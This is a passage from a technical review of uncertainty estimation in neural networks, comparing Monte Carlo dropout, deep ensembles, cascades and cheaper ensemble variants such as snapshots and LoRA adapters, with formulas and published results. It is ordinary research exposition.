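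Another approach calculates the variance directly instead of estimating it from samples. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni and colleagues, 2019) treats dropout as measurement error and uses the standard rules for propagating errors. Switching off a unit with activation $a$ at rate $p$ introduces a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an input covariance $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{T}$, and the method approximates each nonlinear function as linear.

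On nine small regression datasets, this took 0.06 seconds, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 seconds for 10,000 dropout samples. The predicted distributions were similar in quality on eight of the nine.

The full covariance matrix becomes too large in big networks. A layer with 8,192 features would need 67 million entries for every token. For large image networks, Postels and colleagues kept only the variances, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass but ignores correlations. If 100 units carry the same error and the next layer adds them up, the true variance is 100 times the estimate.

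The loss of accuracy was severe in an image-labelling network whose last dropout layer was far from the output. The calculated variance differed from the sampled variance by 94% of the average sampled variance. It still highlighted similar regions of the image and ranked pixels by their chance of error about as well. Calculating the variance instead of sampling it may therefore be good enough for ranking, but not where the size of the variance matters.

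*FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) approximates dropout in language models with a single pass. Its method, MC-FLUE, takes the features from neighbouring layers, which tend to be similar, and mixes them with random weights to create many samples. A small trained model then converts the uncertainty at each token into a score for the whole answer.

The paper compared MC-FLUE with semantic entropy, which generates several answers, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. On one 7-billion-parameter model, MC-FLUE took 15 minutes, while semantic entropy took 76 minutes with ten answers per question. Averaged over eight language models, MC-FLUE's AUROC was higher than semantic entropy's on three question sets (for example, 0.808 against 0.767 on TriviaQA) and lower on two (for example, 0.770 against 0.869 on arithmetic problems). On the newest model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, MC-FLUE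 scored between 0.578 and 0.742 and was worse than semantic entropy on all five sets.

It's doubtful that the method measures the same thing as dropout. The proof that the two agree applies only in a limit where the layers become identical and the random weights stop varying. The samples have no variance in that limit, so the proof doesn't establish that their variance matches dropout's in practice.

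Monte Carlo stochastic depth skips whole blocks of layers at random. Most large networks have skip connections, which add each block's input to its output, so the signal can still get through when a block is skipped. Müller and colleagues tested the method on object detectors. In the cleanest comparison, on a transformer-based detector, both methods used a 20% drop rate, the same six layers and 20 passes. Detection accuracy was lower with stochastic depth (0.463) than with dropout (0.484), but stochastic depth ranked the detections better by uncertainty. As the most uncertain detections were progressively rejected, the average accuracy of the rest was 0.784 with stochastic depth and 0.726 with dropout.

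This changes the kind of randomness but not the number of passes. Skipping a fifth of the blocks would save their computation, but the published algorithm computes every block and then multiplies the outputs of the dropped ones by zero.

### What the variance responds to

Dropout variance depends on the chosen dropout rate and need not shrink as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected to the method on these grounds in 2016. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) later gave a short proof of the second point. If every training example is copied a thousand times, the average loss stays the same for any set of weights, so the best weights and the variance don't change either.

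They call this example somewhat contrived, but the problem also arises with genuinely new data. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and uses it to estimate a temperature from $n$ noisy readings with mean $\bar y$. With dropout, it outputs $w/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise. Averaged over masks, its squared error is, apart from a constant,

$$-2w\bar y + \frac{w^2}{1-p}.$$

This is smallest at $w=(1-p)\bar y$, so the trained model outputs $\bar y$ with probability $1-p$ and zero with probability $p$. The variance of its output is $p(1-p)\bar y^2$, which doesn't include the number of readings.

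This example uses a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 2°C for the error in each reading. The Bayesian column below assumes a flat prior.

| Readings | Bayesian standard deviation | Dropout, $p=0.1$ | Dropout, $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63°C | 3°C | 5°C |
| 1,000 | 0.063°C | 3°C | 5°C |
| 100,000 | 0.0063°C | 3°C | 5°C |

The standard deviation from dropout also depends on the temperature units. In kelvins, the mean is 283 and the standard deviation at $p=0.1$ is 85. A mean of exactly 0°C would give a standard deviation of zero in Celsius, even with very few readings.

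A larger network can reduce the variance by using many units for the same estimate. If 100 weights with independent masks share the estimate, the standard deviation at $p=0.1$ falls from 3°C to 0.33°C. Again, the reduction comes from the number of units rather than the number of readings.

Dropout variance can still be informative. Postels and colleagues explain that training with dropout favours weights that keep the output stable when units are dropped, but only on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, the effects of dropping units need not cancel out, so the output tends to vary more. The variance therefore measures how sensitive an output is to dropped units. It can help rank inputs by familiarity, but it does not measure how much evidence supports each prediction.

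An exploring agent's uncertainty should fall as it learns. Gal and Ghahramani trained an agent in a small simulated world that chose each action using one random dropout pass. It reached a good reward within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that mixed its best known actions with random ones. After about 1,000 batches, however, the dropout agent seemed to do worse. They attribute this to the dropout agent still making random moves after the other agent had stopped exploring, as one would expect if the variance doesn't shrink.

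Defenders reply that the dropout rate can be tuned or learned. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agree that well-calibrated estimates require a search over rates, which they call prohibitive for large models. They instead replace the on/off masks with a continuous approximation, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. Some evidence also suggests that the rate can matter less than in the temperature example. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiments, networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended training with almost the same uncertainty.

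Learning the dropout rate lets the variance shrink as data accumulate. In the temperature example, matching the Bayesian answer requires a rate of about 0.4% after 10 readings and 0.00004% after 100,000. But a layer normally has one rate for all inputs, so it can't suit both a quantity measured 10 times and one measured 100,000 times. Osband and colleagues add that the method doesn't guarantee how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference.

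Sarhangzadeh and colleagues compared five dropout passes with five-member ensembles, which need the same compute to run but five times as much to train. On four image-labelling tasks, the correlation between uncertainty and error was slightly lower for dropout (for example, 0.797 against 0.800 on aerial photographs of roads). The gap was wider for detecting unfamiliar images. A classifier trained on photographs of objects distinguished them from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.842 using dropout and 0.919 using an ensemble. The ensemble also did better on two of the other three classification sets, but worse on the third.

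### Language models trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout requires no extra training only if the model already uses dropout, and many large language models don't. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that reports on recent open models such as LLaMA mention no dropout. The paper compares versions of BERT-base and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The versions without dropout did best on every measure. One likely reason is that modern pretraining goes through most of its text only once, so there is less overfitting to prevent. Adding dropout just to get uncertainty estimates may therefore make the model worse.

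Turning dropout on after training can degrade a network that was trained without it. Liu and colleagues consider Monte Carlo dropout infeasible for many popular language models because those models don't include dropout. Müller and colleagues had to adapt their detectors before the random layers worked well. With little fine-tuning, the detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 1%, so the researchers trained two of the three for 20 passes through the training data with the random layers active. For a language model, fine-tuning with dropout would take far less compute than pretraining again. Another option is to confine the randomness to small Bayesian adapters.

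Dropout at inference can reduce accuracy even in models from families that normally train with it. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small language models (up to 355 million parameters) to judge whether answers were right, then ran each model 100 times with 10% dropout. Ten of the 19 became less accurate, and the worst fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing.

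These figures probably overstate the loss of accuracy, because Caiado and Hahsler averaged the accuracy of the individual passes. Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions first, which usually cancels some of the errors. They also found that 60% dropout lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points on factual questions and by only one on commonsense reasoning, but many of the models scored close to chance on the reasoning questions even without dropout, so their accuracy could not fall much.

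Liu and colleagues propose a gentler method for models without dropout. They add small random amounts to the activations in the upper layers of a trained model, generate ten answers and measure how much the final answers vary. On school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, this gave an AUROC of 0.761 for detecting wrong answers, up from 0.716 with ordinary random sampling. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 24.1%. The variance has the same weakness as dropout's, because its scale depends on the noise level the developer chooses as well as on what the model has learned.

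## Whether a full ensemble is worth its price as models grow

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more ensemble members and one bigger network. The ensemble is worthwhile if it improves predictions as much as the bigger network would, or if the disagreement among its members is useful enough to make up for a smaller improvement.

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their apparent advantage narrows once each member is calibrated, so that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

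### The case for one larger network

The best-known argument against ensembles comes from image classification. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, with five copies of each design. They compared the resulting ensembles with 215 single networks from earlier work.

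An ensemble's uncertainty can be split much as it is in the entropy formula, but using a quadratic measure, $U(q) = 1 - \sum_y q(y)^2$, where $q(y)$ is the predicted probability of class $y$. The uncertainty of the average prediction then equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 95% and 5%, their average uncertainty is 0.095 and the variance is 0.405. These add up to 0.5, the uncertainty of their average prediction of 50%.

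As expected, the variance was higher on photographs from a different source than on photographs like the training data. But the difference almost disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared only photographs on which the members were equally unsure on average. Disagreement between members therefore added almost no information about whether a photograph came from the new source beyond what their average uncertainty already provided.

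They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome) of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Both also improved on a single small network on much the same images. The correlation between their per-image gains was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about what one would expect from two ensembles of equal quality.

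The variance of the members' predictions on an image equals the amount by which averaging them lowers the Brier score on that image, so the members tend to disagree on the images where a larger network would do better. Abe and colleagues concluded that they had yet to find a reason, beyond practical ones, to prefer an ensemble over a well-chosen single model. They noted, however, that training a single model to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

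Two things limit the conclusion. First, the shifted test sets all contained the same classes as the training data, so the experiments did not test whether disagreement among ensemble members helps to recognise new classes. Second, a developer who has only the larger network does not know which of its predictions a still larger one would change, whereas disagreement gives an estimate of this without training another network.

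### Running the second member only for close decisions

Ensembles look better if the extra members run only on some inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, start from a system that answers when its uncertainty is below some threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. A second network can only be useful if it might change that decision. Their method has three steps:

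1. Run the first network and compute its uncertainty.
2. If the uncertainty is far from the threshold on either side, accept or reject the answer at once.
3. If it falls in a window around the threshold, run the second network too and decide from the averaged prediction.

Earlier cascades passed every input above some level of uncertainty to the second network. That works well when the goal is accuracy, but it wastes computation here because the system will reject the most uncertain answers anyway. Xia and Bouganis instead set the window to cover the 10% of inputs on either side of the threshold, so the second network runs on about a fifth of all inputs.

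They tested this on ImageNet with several network designs. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, when at most 5% of accepted answers are allowed to be wrong.

| System | Answers accepted | Multiply-adds per image | Delay on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 billion | 39.7 ms |
| Two networks, always | 57.5% | 8.18 billion | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 4.91 billion | 50.6 ms |

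The cascade keeps most of the ensemble's gain while using 20% more computation than a single network. With EfficientNet, another network design, a cascade of two mid-sized networks accepted about as many answers as a single network two sizes larger, using less than 30% of the computation. On this task, cascades did better than larger single networks at every level of computation tested.

Xia and Bouganis also tested images of objects from outside the training classes. Enlarging a network did not reliably improve its detection of these images and sometimes made it worse, while adding a member to the ensemble consistently helped. Abe and colleagues' work lacks this kind of test. The cascade can slow down on such images because more of them may fall inside the window. Resetting the window based on the uncertainties observed during use fixed this and requires no labels.

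A cascade reduces only the compute per input and the average delay. The developer still has to train every member and keep it in memory. If the same approach worked for a five-member ensemble of the 70-billion-parameter reference model, and the other four members scored only a fifth of the first member's answers, the ensemble would average 1.8 times the compute of one model per token instead of five times.

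The cascade saves compute by accepting the first network's most confident answers without running the second, so it misses any disagreement on those answers. This is a drawback when the purpose of measuring disagreement is to catch confident mistakes. Running the second network on a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how often the two disagree.

### Disagreement between large ensembles

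Ensemble members can disagree less simply because each one already averages many predictions. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows this with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Each member averages the predictions of $M$ networks drawn from the same training procedure. As $M$ grows, these averages all approach the same expected prediction, so the disagreement between members goes to zero.

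Suppose, for example, that half of all trained networks would give "yes" 95% and the other half 5%. Among single networks, the expected disagreement is 0.495 nats. Among ensembles of ten networks each, it falls to 0.042 nats, and among ensembles of 100 to 0.004. The networks are as divided as before, but almost all of their disagreement is now inside the ensembles:

total disagreement = disagreement between ensembles + average disagreement within them.

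Kirsch tested this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, grouped first as 24 single networks, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with one another on unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, and their disagreement became slightly less useful for detecting those pictures.

Kirsch suggests that a single large network may already be an implicit ensemble. A wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, which may average out their differences much as an ensemble does. If so, comparing several large networks is like comparing several ensembles.

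The evidence is suggestive, though Kirsch says that the experiments do not prove the mechanism. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, although accuracy stayed about the same and disagreement became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch then searched one wide network for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the digits well but overlapped as little as possible. The ten resulting networks disagreed nearly as much as a separately trained ensemble, but they detected unfamiliar images less well than the original wide network did using the entropy of its output.

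Disagreement between ensemble members can fall as models grow because the models make fewer errors or because their errors become more alike. To distinguish the two, a developer has to compare disagreement with the error that remains.

### How much of the error disagreement reveals

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made that comparison for language models in November 2026. They use the fact that the average member's reducible loss splits exactly in two:

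average reducible loss = spread + reducible loss of the pooled prediction.

Spread is the loss that pooling removes. The last term is the shared error, which no comparison between the members can reveal.

Their preferred pooling method averages the members' log probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The spread at each point in a text then depends only on the predictions, not on which token comes next. Here is the split, in nats, for two members answering a yes/no question.

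| Probability of "yes" from each member | True probability | Average reducible loss | Spread | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 95% | 1.325 | 0.830 | 0.495 |
| 95% and 95% | 50% | 0.830 | 0 | 0.830 |

In the first row, pooling removes all of the reducible loss because the pooled prediction of 50% is correct. In the second, the members disagree just as much, but the pooled prediction is still wrong. In the third, all members make the same error, so the spread is zero.

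Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in 72 ensembles of public models, on web text collected in August 2026, and in their own character-level models. In each family, the spread fell with the number of parameters $N$ approximately as a power law,

$$\text{spread} \approx c\,N^{-\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ between 0.118 and 0.200 in the public families. A model ten times larger therefore keeps between 76% and 63% of the spread. In the character-level models, $\gamma$ was only 0.082, which leaves 83%.

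Shared error fell faster than disagreement in every family, so the visible share, meaning the fraction of the reducible loss that shows up as disagreement, grows with model size. The table gives the fitted changes. The figures for a billion parameters come from the same fits, and the ranges in the last column reflect uncertainty about the irreducible loss.

| Family | Spread left after tenfold growth | Shared error left after tenfold growth | Visible share at 1 billion parameters | Visible share at 1 trillion |
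|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 63% | 52% | 11.7% | 19.3% (12.0–22.6%) |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 69% | 57% | 10.6% | 17.0% (10.2–20.2%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 70% | 55% | 10.4% | 19.3% (11.1–23.4%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 76% | 53% | 14.4% | 33.4% (17.4–42.3%) |
| Delphi | 63% | 47% | 9.5% | 20.1% (10.6–25.2%) |

The Qwen pairs have the highest visible share, probably in part because they are the only pairs whose members come from different generations with different training data.

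The last column extrapolates far beyond the models tested, and for Pythia even one billion parameters is larger than any model in the fit. The Pythia fit also depends on which models it includes. With the two smallest sizes added, a tenfold increase in model size leaves 73% of the spread instead of 63%.

The share of reducible loss that a full ensemble reveals grows with model size, which favors ensembles, but it starts low. If the trend continues, these fits imply that an ensemble of trillion-parameter models trained from different seeds would reveal only about a fifth of its members' reducible loss.

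The trend also depends on the irreducible loss, which must be subtracted from the measured loss to calculate the visible share. Nobody knows its value for web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss of any model they tested, which the irreducible loss can't exceed. If the irreducible loss were zero, the visible share would shrink with size in all the public families. For the share to grow in every family, the irreducible loss has to be above about 0.20 nats per byte, which is not far below the estimated range.

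The power law for spread doesn't depend on this estimate, and it held on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. In the character-level models, more training data barely changed the spread beyond about 25 bytes of text per parameter. This fits poorly with the common interpretation of disagreement as uncertainty that more data would remove.

### When more members beat a larger model

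The same laws give a rule for choosing between an ensemble and a larger model. The loss of an ensemble of $S$ members is lower than the members' average loss by the spread. The ensemble is therefore better if its spread is larger than the improvement from using the same budget for one larger model.

Suppose that the size-dependent part of a model's loss is $a N^{-\eta}$, and that the alternative to $S$ members is one model with $S$ times the parameters, trained on the same text. The ensemble has the lower loss when

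$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right) c\,N^{-\gamma} > a\left(1-S^{-\eta}\right)N^{-\eta}.$$

Since $\eta$ was larger than $\gamma$ in every family, the right side shrinks faster as models grow, and the ensemble must eventually win if both laws continue to hold. The crossover comes when each member has

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{a\,(1-S^{-\eta})}{c\,(1-1/S)}\right]^{1/(\eta-\gamma)}$$

parameters. It comes later if the single larger model also gets more training text, as it would when a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way.

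The formula is sensitive to its inputs because $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are close. For Pythia, they are 0.191 and 0.138, so the exponent outside the brackets is about 19. A 10% error in the ratio inside the brackets changes the crossover size by a factor of six.

The crossover estimates are correspondingly imprecise. For two Pythia members against one model of twice the size, the crossover is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models at equal training compute, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the irreducible loss, and errors in the fitted laws would widen them. Adding a third member becomes worthwhile only at larger sizes, at the earliest 1.3 trillion parameters per member for DataDecide and 170 trillion for Pythia.

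The larger model won most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparisons, but not all. Two 371-million-parameter DataDecide models had a pooled loss 0.0056 nats per byte lower than that of one 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. The pair only tied with a 598-million-parameter model that used about the same training compute as the pair but was trained on more text. Ensembles also won more often on the specialised material, where the spread could be several times higher than on web text.

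A developer of today's largest models therefore can't tell from these laws whether a second full member would lower the loss more than a larger model would. The answer is clearer for a third, fourth or fifth member, where the main reason to spend the compute would have to be the disagreement that the member reveals.

### When text runs out

The comparison changes if there is no more text to train on. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out that pretraining compute grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They simulated a shortage by limiting every model to 200 million training tokens, which could be repeated as often as was useful.

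With ordinary settings, larger models eventually got worse because they overfitted. Kim and colleagues prevented this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and the researchers could estimate the limit it was approaching.

| Approach, all with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| One model, ordinary settings | 3.75 |
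| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter members | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of members of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of just three models of 300 million parameters did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that an ordinary single model would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. The saving was large even without extrapolation, since five models of 1.4 billion parameters matched an ordinary model with 3.75 times as much text.

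Ensembles did best when each member was trained with about twice as many passes through the text and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model, even though this made each member overfit more. A developer who tunes one model and then trains an ensemble with the same settings will therefore get a worse ensemble than they could have.

Kim and colleagues found similar gains when they trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens, a single model trained on the text repeatedly averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, an ensemble of two averaged 38.8%, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained once on the full 73 billion tokens, with the usual settings, averaged 39.2%.

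Where suitable text is scarce, as in a specialised field, a developer may therefore want an ensemble for its predictions alone, and would get the disagreement between its members without extra training. This is less certain for general pretraining at full scale. The experiments that trained models from scratch used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the reference model's 15 trillion, although the fitted trends suggest that the savings persist with more text.

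Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an eight-member ensemble, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The single model avoids the extra compute needed to serve the ensemble, but it can't provide an uncertainty estimate based on disagreement between members.

### Does disagreement follow the data or the training?

Young objects that disagreement among an ensemble's members depends on the training procedure as well as on what the data leave uncertain. A small example shows how the scale of the random starting weights affects this disagreement.

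A linear model with two weights predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If its only training example has inputs $(1, 0)$, gradient descent adjusts $w_1$ until the prediction is right, but $w_2$ is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the loss and keeps its random starting value. In an ensemble of such models, each member's prediction for the input $(0, 1)$ is its own starting value of $w_2$. If the starting values have standard deviation $\alpha$, the predictions have variance $\alpha^2$.

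Suppose the true $w_2$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The data contain no information about $w_2$, so the correct variance is $\tau^2$. The ensemble's estimate is therefore $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct variance. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the estimate is 1% of the correct variance, and if $\alpha$ is ten times $\tau$, it is 100 times the correct variance.

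Young proves the same for any linear model with more weights than examples, provided the labels contain no noise. If $Px$ is the part of an input $x$ that the training inputs do not cover, the ensemble's variance is $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$ and the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the measured variance was typically within 2% of the formula.

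Despite this objection, the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the correct calculation would, because both variances in the formula contain the same factor $\lVert Px\rVert^2$. Only the scale is wrong. A correct ranking may be enough for deciding which answers to check first, but it is not enough for setting a fixed threshold or adding an uncertainty term to a reward, because those also depend on the scale.

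The example also weakens one argument for implicit ensembles, in which Kirsch cites a theory that infinitely wide networks all reach the same predictor, whatever their starting weights. Such networks behave like linear models in their weights, so their random starting values can persist through training, as in the example, unless the starting network's output is negligible.

Young's other case is worse because the ranking can be lost too. It again uses the problem with two regions of inputs, where the training data contain no information about the second region. This time the networks train on many versions of the problem, half with one answer in the second region and half with the other. The best prediction there is then 50%, and every network learns it. When the two possible answers are probabilities of 90% and 10%, the correct disagreement is 0.368 nats. Eight small networks disagreed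 by 0.231 nats early in training but by only 0.00035 at the end. Language models may do something similar when they learn, from a vast range of text, to spread probability over the possible answers to questions they can't resolve.

One reply is to tie each member to a prior, so that the scale of the disagreement no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of starting weights. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) calls this anchored ensembling. Each member draws its own set of anchor weights from the prior distribution, and training penalises it for moving away from them. As *SAE* (2022) writes it, with a normal prior of covariance $\Sigma$ and anchor weights $\theta_{\text{anc}}$, each member minimises

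$$-\ln p(\text{data}\mid\theta) - \ln \mathcal{N}(\theta;\ \theta_{\text{anc}},\ \Sigma).$$

In the two-weight example, the data don't constrain $w_2$, so the penalty pulls it all the way to its anchor. The anchors have standard deviation $\tau$, so $w_2$ has the correct variance, $\tau^2$, across the ensemble, wherever training started.

Ordinary weight decay is a similar penalty, but it pulls every member towards zero. In the example, it would eventually make $w_2$ zero in all of them, and the disagreement would disappear. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2018) describes how members overfit without a penalty but become too similar with the usual one. This may be one reason Kim and colleagues' ensembles did best with less weight decay than single models did.

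Drawing anchors from the prior is exact only in special cases. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* identifies two: weights that the data don't constrain and weights that are perfectly correlated. Otherwise it is approximate. For example, suppose the data contain one noisy measurement of a weight, and the noise has the same variance as the prior. The correct variance is half the prior variance, but each anchored member settles midway between the measurement and its anchor, so the variance among members is only a quarter of the prior variance.

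The penalty takes almost no extra compute, and a program can regenerate the anchors from a random seed instead of storing them. Choosing the prior is harder, because nobody knows what distribution the weights of a 70-billion-parameter network should have before training. The developer therefore still chooses the scale, although the choice is now explicit. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* tested the method on regression, image classification, sentiment analysis and reinforcement learning, all with networks far smaller than today's language models.

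Separating spread from shared error answers part of Young's objection without a prior. If random starting weights make the members disagree more, they also raise the members' average loss, and pooling removes that increase. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saw this when they rewarded character-level models for disagreeing. The spread rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' own losses rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the pooled prediction barely improved.

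With logarithmic pooling, the members' average reducible loss at any point in a text is at least as large as their spread there, however they were trained. A high spread therefore shows that the members are in error, even if the spread comes from their random starting weights rather than a gap in the data. But the error can still be large when the spread is low. In Young's two-region problem, the trained networks agree on 50% where the truth is 90% or 10%, so their entire reducible loss of 0.368 nats is shared error.

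## Cheaper ensemble members: shared training, adapters and borrowed models

A developer can build a five-member ensemble without training, storing and serving five complete networks. The members can share part of their training or most of their weights, and some can be models that other organisations have already trained. However, sharing tends to make the members' errors more alike.

### Several members from one training run

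A snapshot ensemble takes all its members from a single training run. Training normally ends by gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, so that the network settles into a region of low loss. The snapshot method instead varies the rate in cycles, as Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *RBUE*. The network settles into a new local minimum in each cycle, and the program saves a copy there as an ensemble member.

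Five snapshots take about as much compute to train as one network. For the 70-billion-parameter reference model, they would still occupy 700 GB and need five forward passes per token.

Snapshot ensembles usually improve accuracy less than ensembles of separately trained members do. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, compared ensembles of 16 image classifiers built on transformers, the design that language models use. On photographs in 100 classes, a single network was right 76.6% of the time, the snapshots 77.0% and 16 separately fine-tuned networks 79.8%. On photographs of skin lesions, the snapshots came closer to the separate networks in accuracy (84.9% against 85.8%, with 84.1% for a single network) and had a lower log loss than they did.

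A compromise is to share only the first part of training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this late branching with their character-level models. They saved a partly trained model and continued from it with the remaining text in a new order. They then compared the spread between the two versions with the spread between two fully independent runs. If $f$ is the fraction of training that the members share, the result is roughly

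$$\text{share of spread lost} \approx 0.857\,f^{\,0.445}.$$

Training five members takes the compute of $f + 5(1-f)$ runs. The last column of the table shows the reduction in loss from pooling the five members, as a percentage of the reduction from an unlimited ensemble of independent members. It uses the earlier rule that $M$ members achieve $1-1/M$ of the possible reduction.

| Shared training | Runs for five members | Spread kept | Loss removed by pooling |
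|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 69% | 55% |
| 50% | 3 | 37% | 30% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 18% | 15% |

By this measure, late branching is a poor choice for anyone with enough compute for a second full run. Two independent members take two runs and remove 50%, which is more than five members that branch halfway and take three runs. Four independent members remove 75%, compared with 55% for five that branch after a tenth of training, and they need less compute to train and serve. Branching makes more sense when there is compute for fewer than two runs, or when a developer already has a saved checkpoint from partway through training.

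The 90% row is an extrapolation, since the latest branch came after 62.5% of training. It is probably too optimistic, because the formula still predicts 14% of the spread when members share all their training and are therefore identical. But larger models may keep more of the spread than the formula predicts. At the latest branch, the share kept rose from 25% in a model with about 2.7 million parameters to 38% in one with 170 million.

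Rewarding the branches for disagreeing doesn't restore what they lose by sharing. In the experiment described earlier, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave such a reward to one branch while its partner trained normally. These are the results for a model with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte:

| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Loss of the pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late branch | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
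| Late branch with reward | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent runs | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The reward closed only 3% of the gap in pooled loss between the late branch and the independent runs. A branch gets the reward for any move away from its partner's prediction, including a move away from the truth. Most of the extra disagreement therefore came from new errors and revealed little of the error the two members already shared.

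### One set of weights, several members

Members can also share most of their weights, which cuts the memory they need. BatchEnsemble keeps a single weight matrix $U$ for each layer and gives member $i$ two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weights are

$$W_i = U \odot (r_i s_i^{T}),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The weight that connects input $b$ to output $a$ is the shared weight times entry $a$ of $r_i$ and entry $b$ of $s_i$. In effect, each member turns the layer's inputs and outputs up or down by its own amounts. The system never has to build $W_i$, because

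$$W_i x = r_i \odot \big(U(s_i \odot x)\big).$$

It can scale the inputs by $s_i$, apply the shared matrix, then scale the outputs by $r_i$.

A layer with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs has $mn$ shared weights, and each member adds $m+n$. If $m$ and $n$ are both 8,192, the shared matrix has 67.1 million weights and each member adds 16,384. Five members add 81,920, or 0.12% of the shared weights.

A LoRA ensemble starts from a pretrained model and freezes it. Each member adds its own low-rank correction, the LoRA adapter, so its weights are

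$$W_i = W_{\text{pretrained}} + B_i A_i.$$

$B_i$ has $r$ columns and $A_i$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is small. In the same layer, an adapter of rank 8 has $8 \times (8{,}192 + 8{,}192) = 131{,}072$ weights, so five members add 1% to the layer's weights. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A_i$ and zeros in $B_i$, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained model.

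Packed-Ensembles instead divide a network into smaller ones. The method splits each layer into groups of units, with no connections between groups, and each group belongs to a different member. Splitting the 8,192-wide layer into four groups leaves four matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, or 16.8 million weights in total. Doubling the layer's width before the split brings the total back to 67.1 million. Each member needs less memory and computation because it is smaller than the original network. The method is hard to apply to a language model that is already trained, since the split removes most of the connections the model learned to use.

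For the reference model, rank-8 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer (the query and value matrices) take about 33 MB per member. The four accounts for five members are then:

| Account | Five separate models | Five snapshots | Five LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 pretraining runs | 1 pretraining run | 1 pretraining run and 5 short fine-tuning runs |
| Memory for weights | 700 GB | 700 GB | 140.2 GB |
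| Compute per token (operations) | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Delay, relative to one model | 1 to 5 times | 1 to 5 times | 1 to 5 times |

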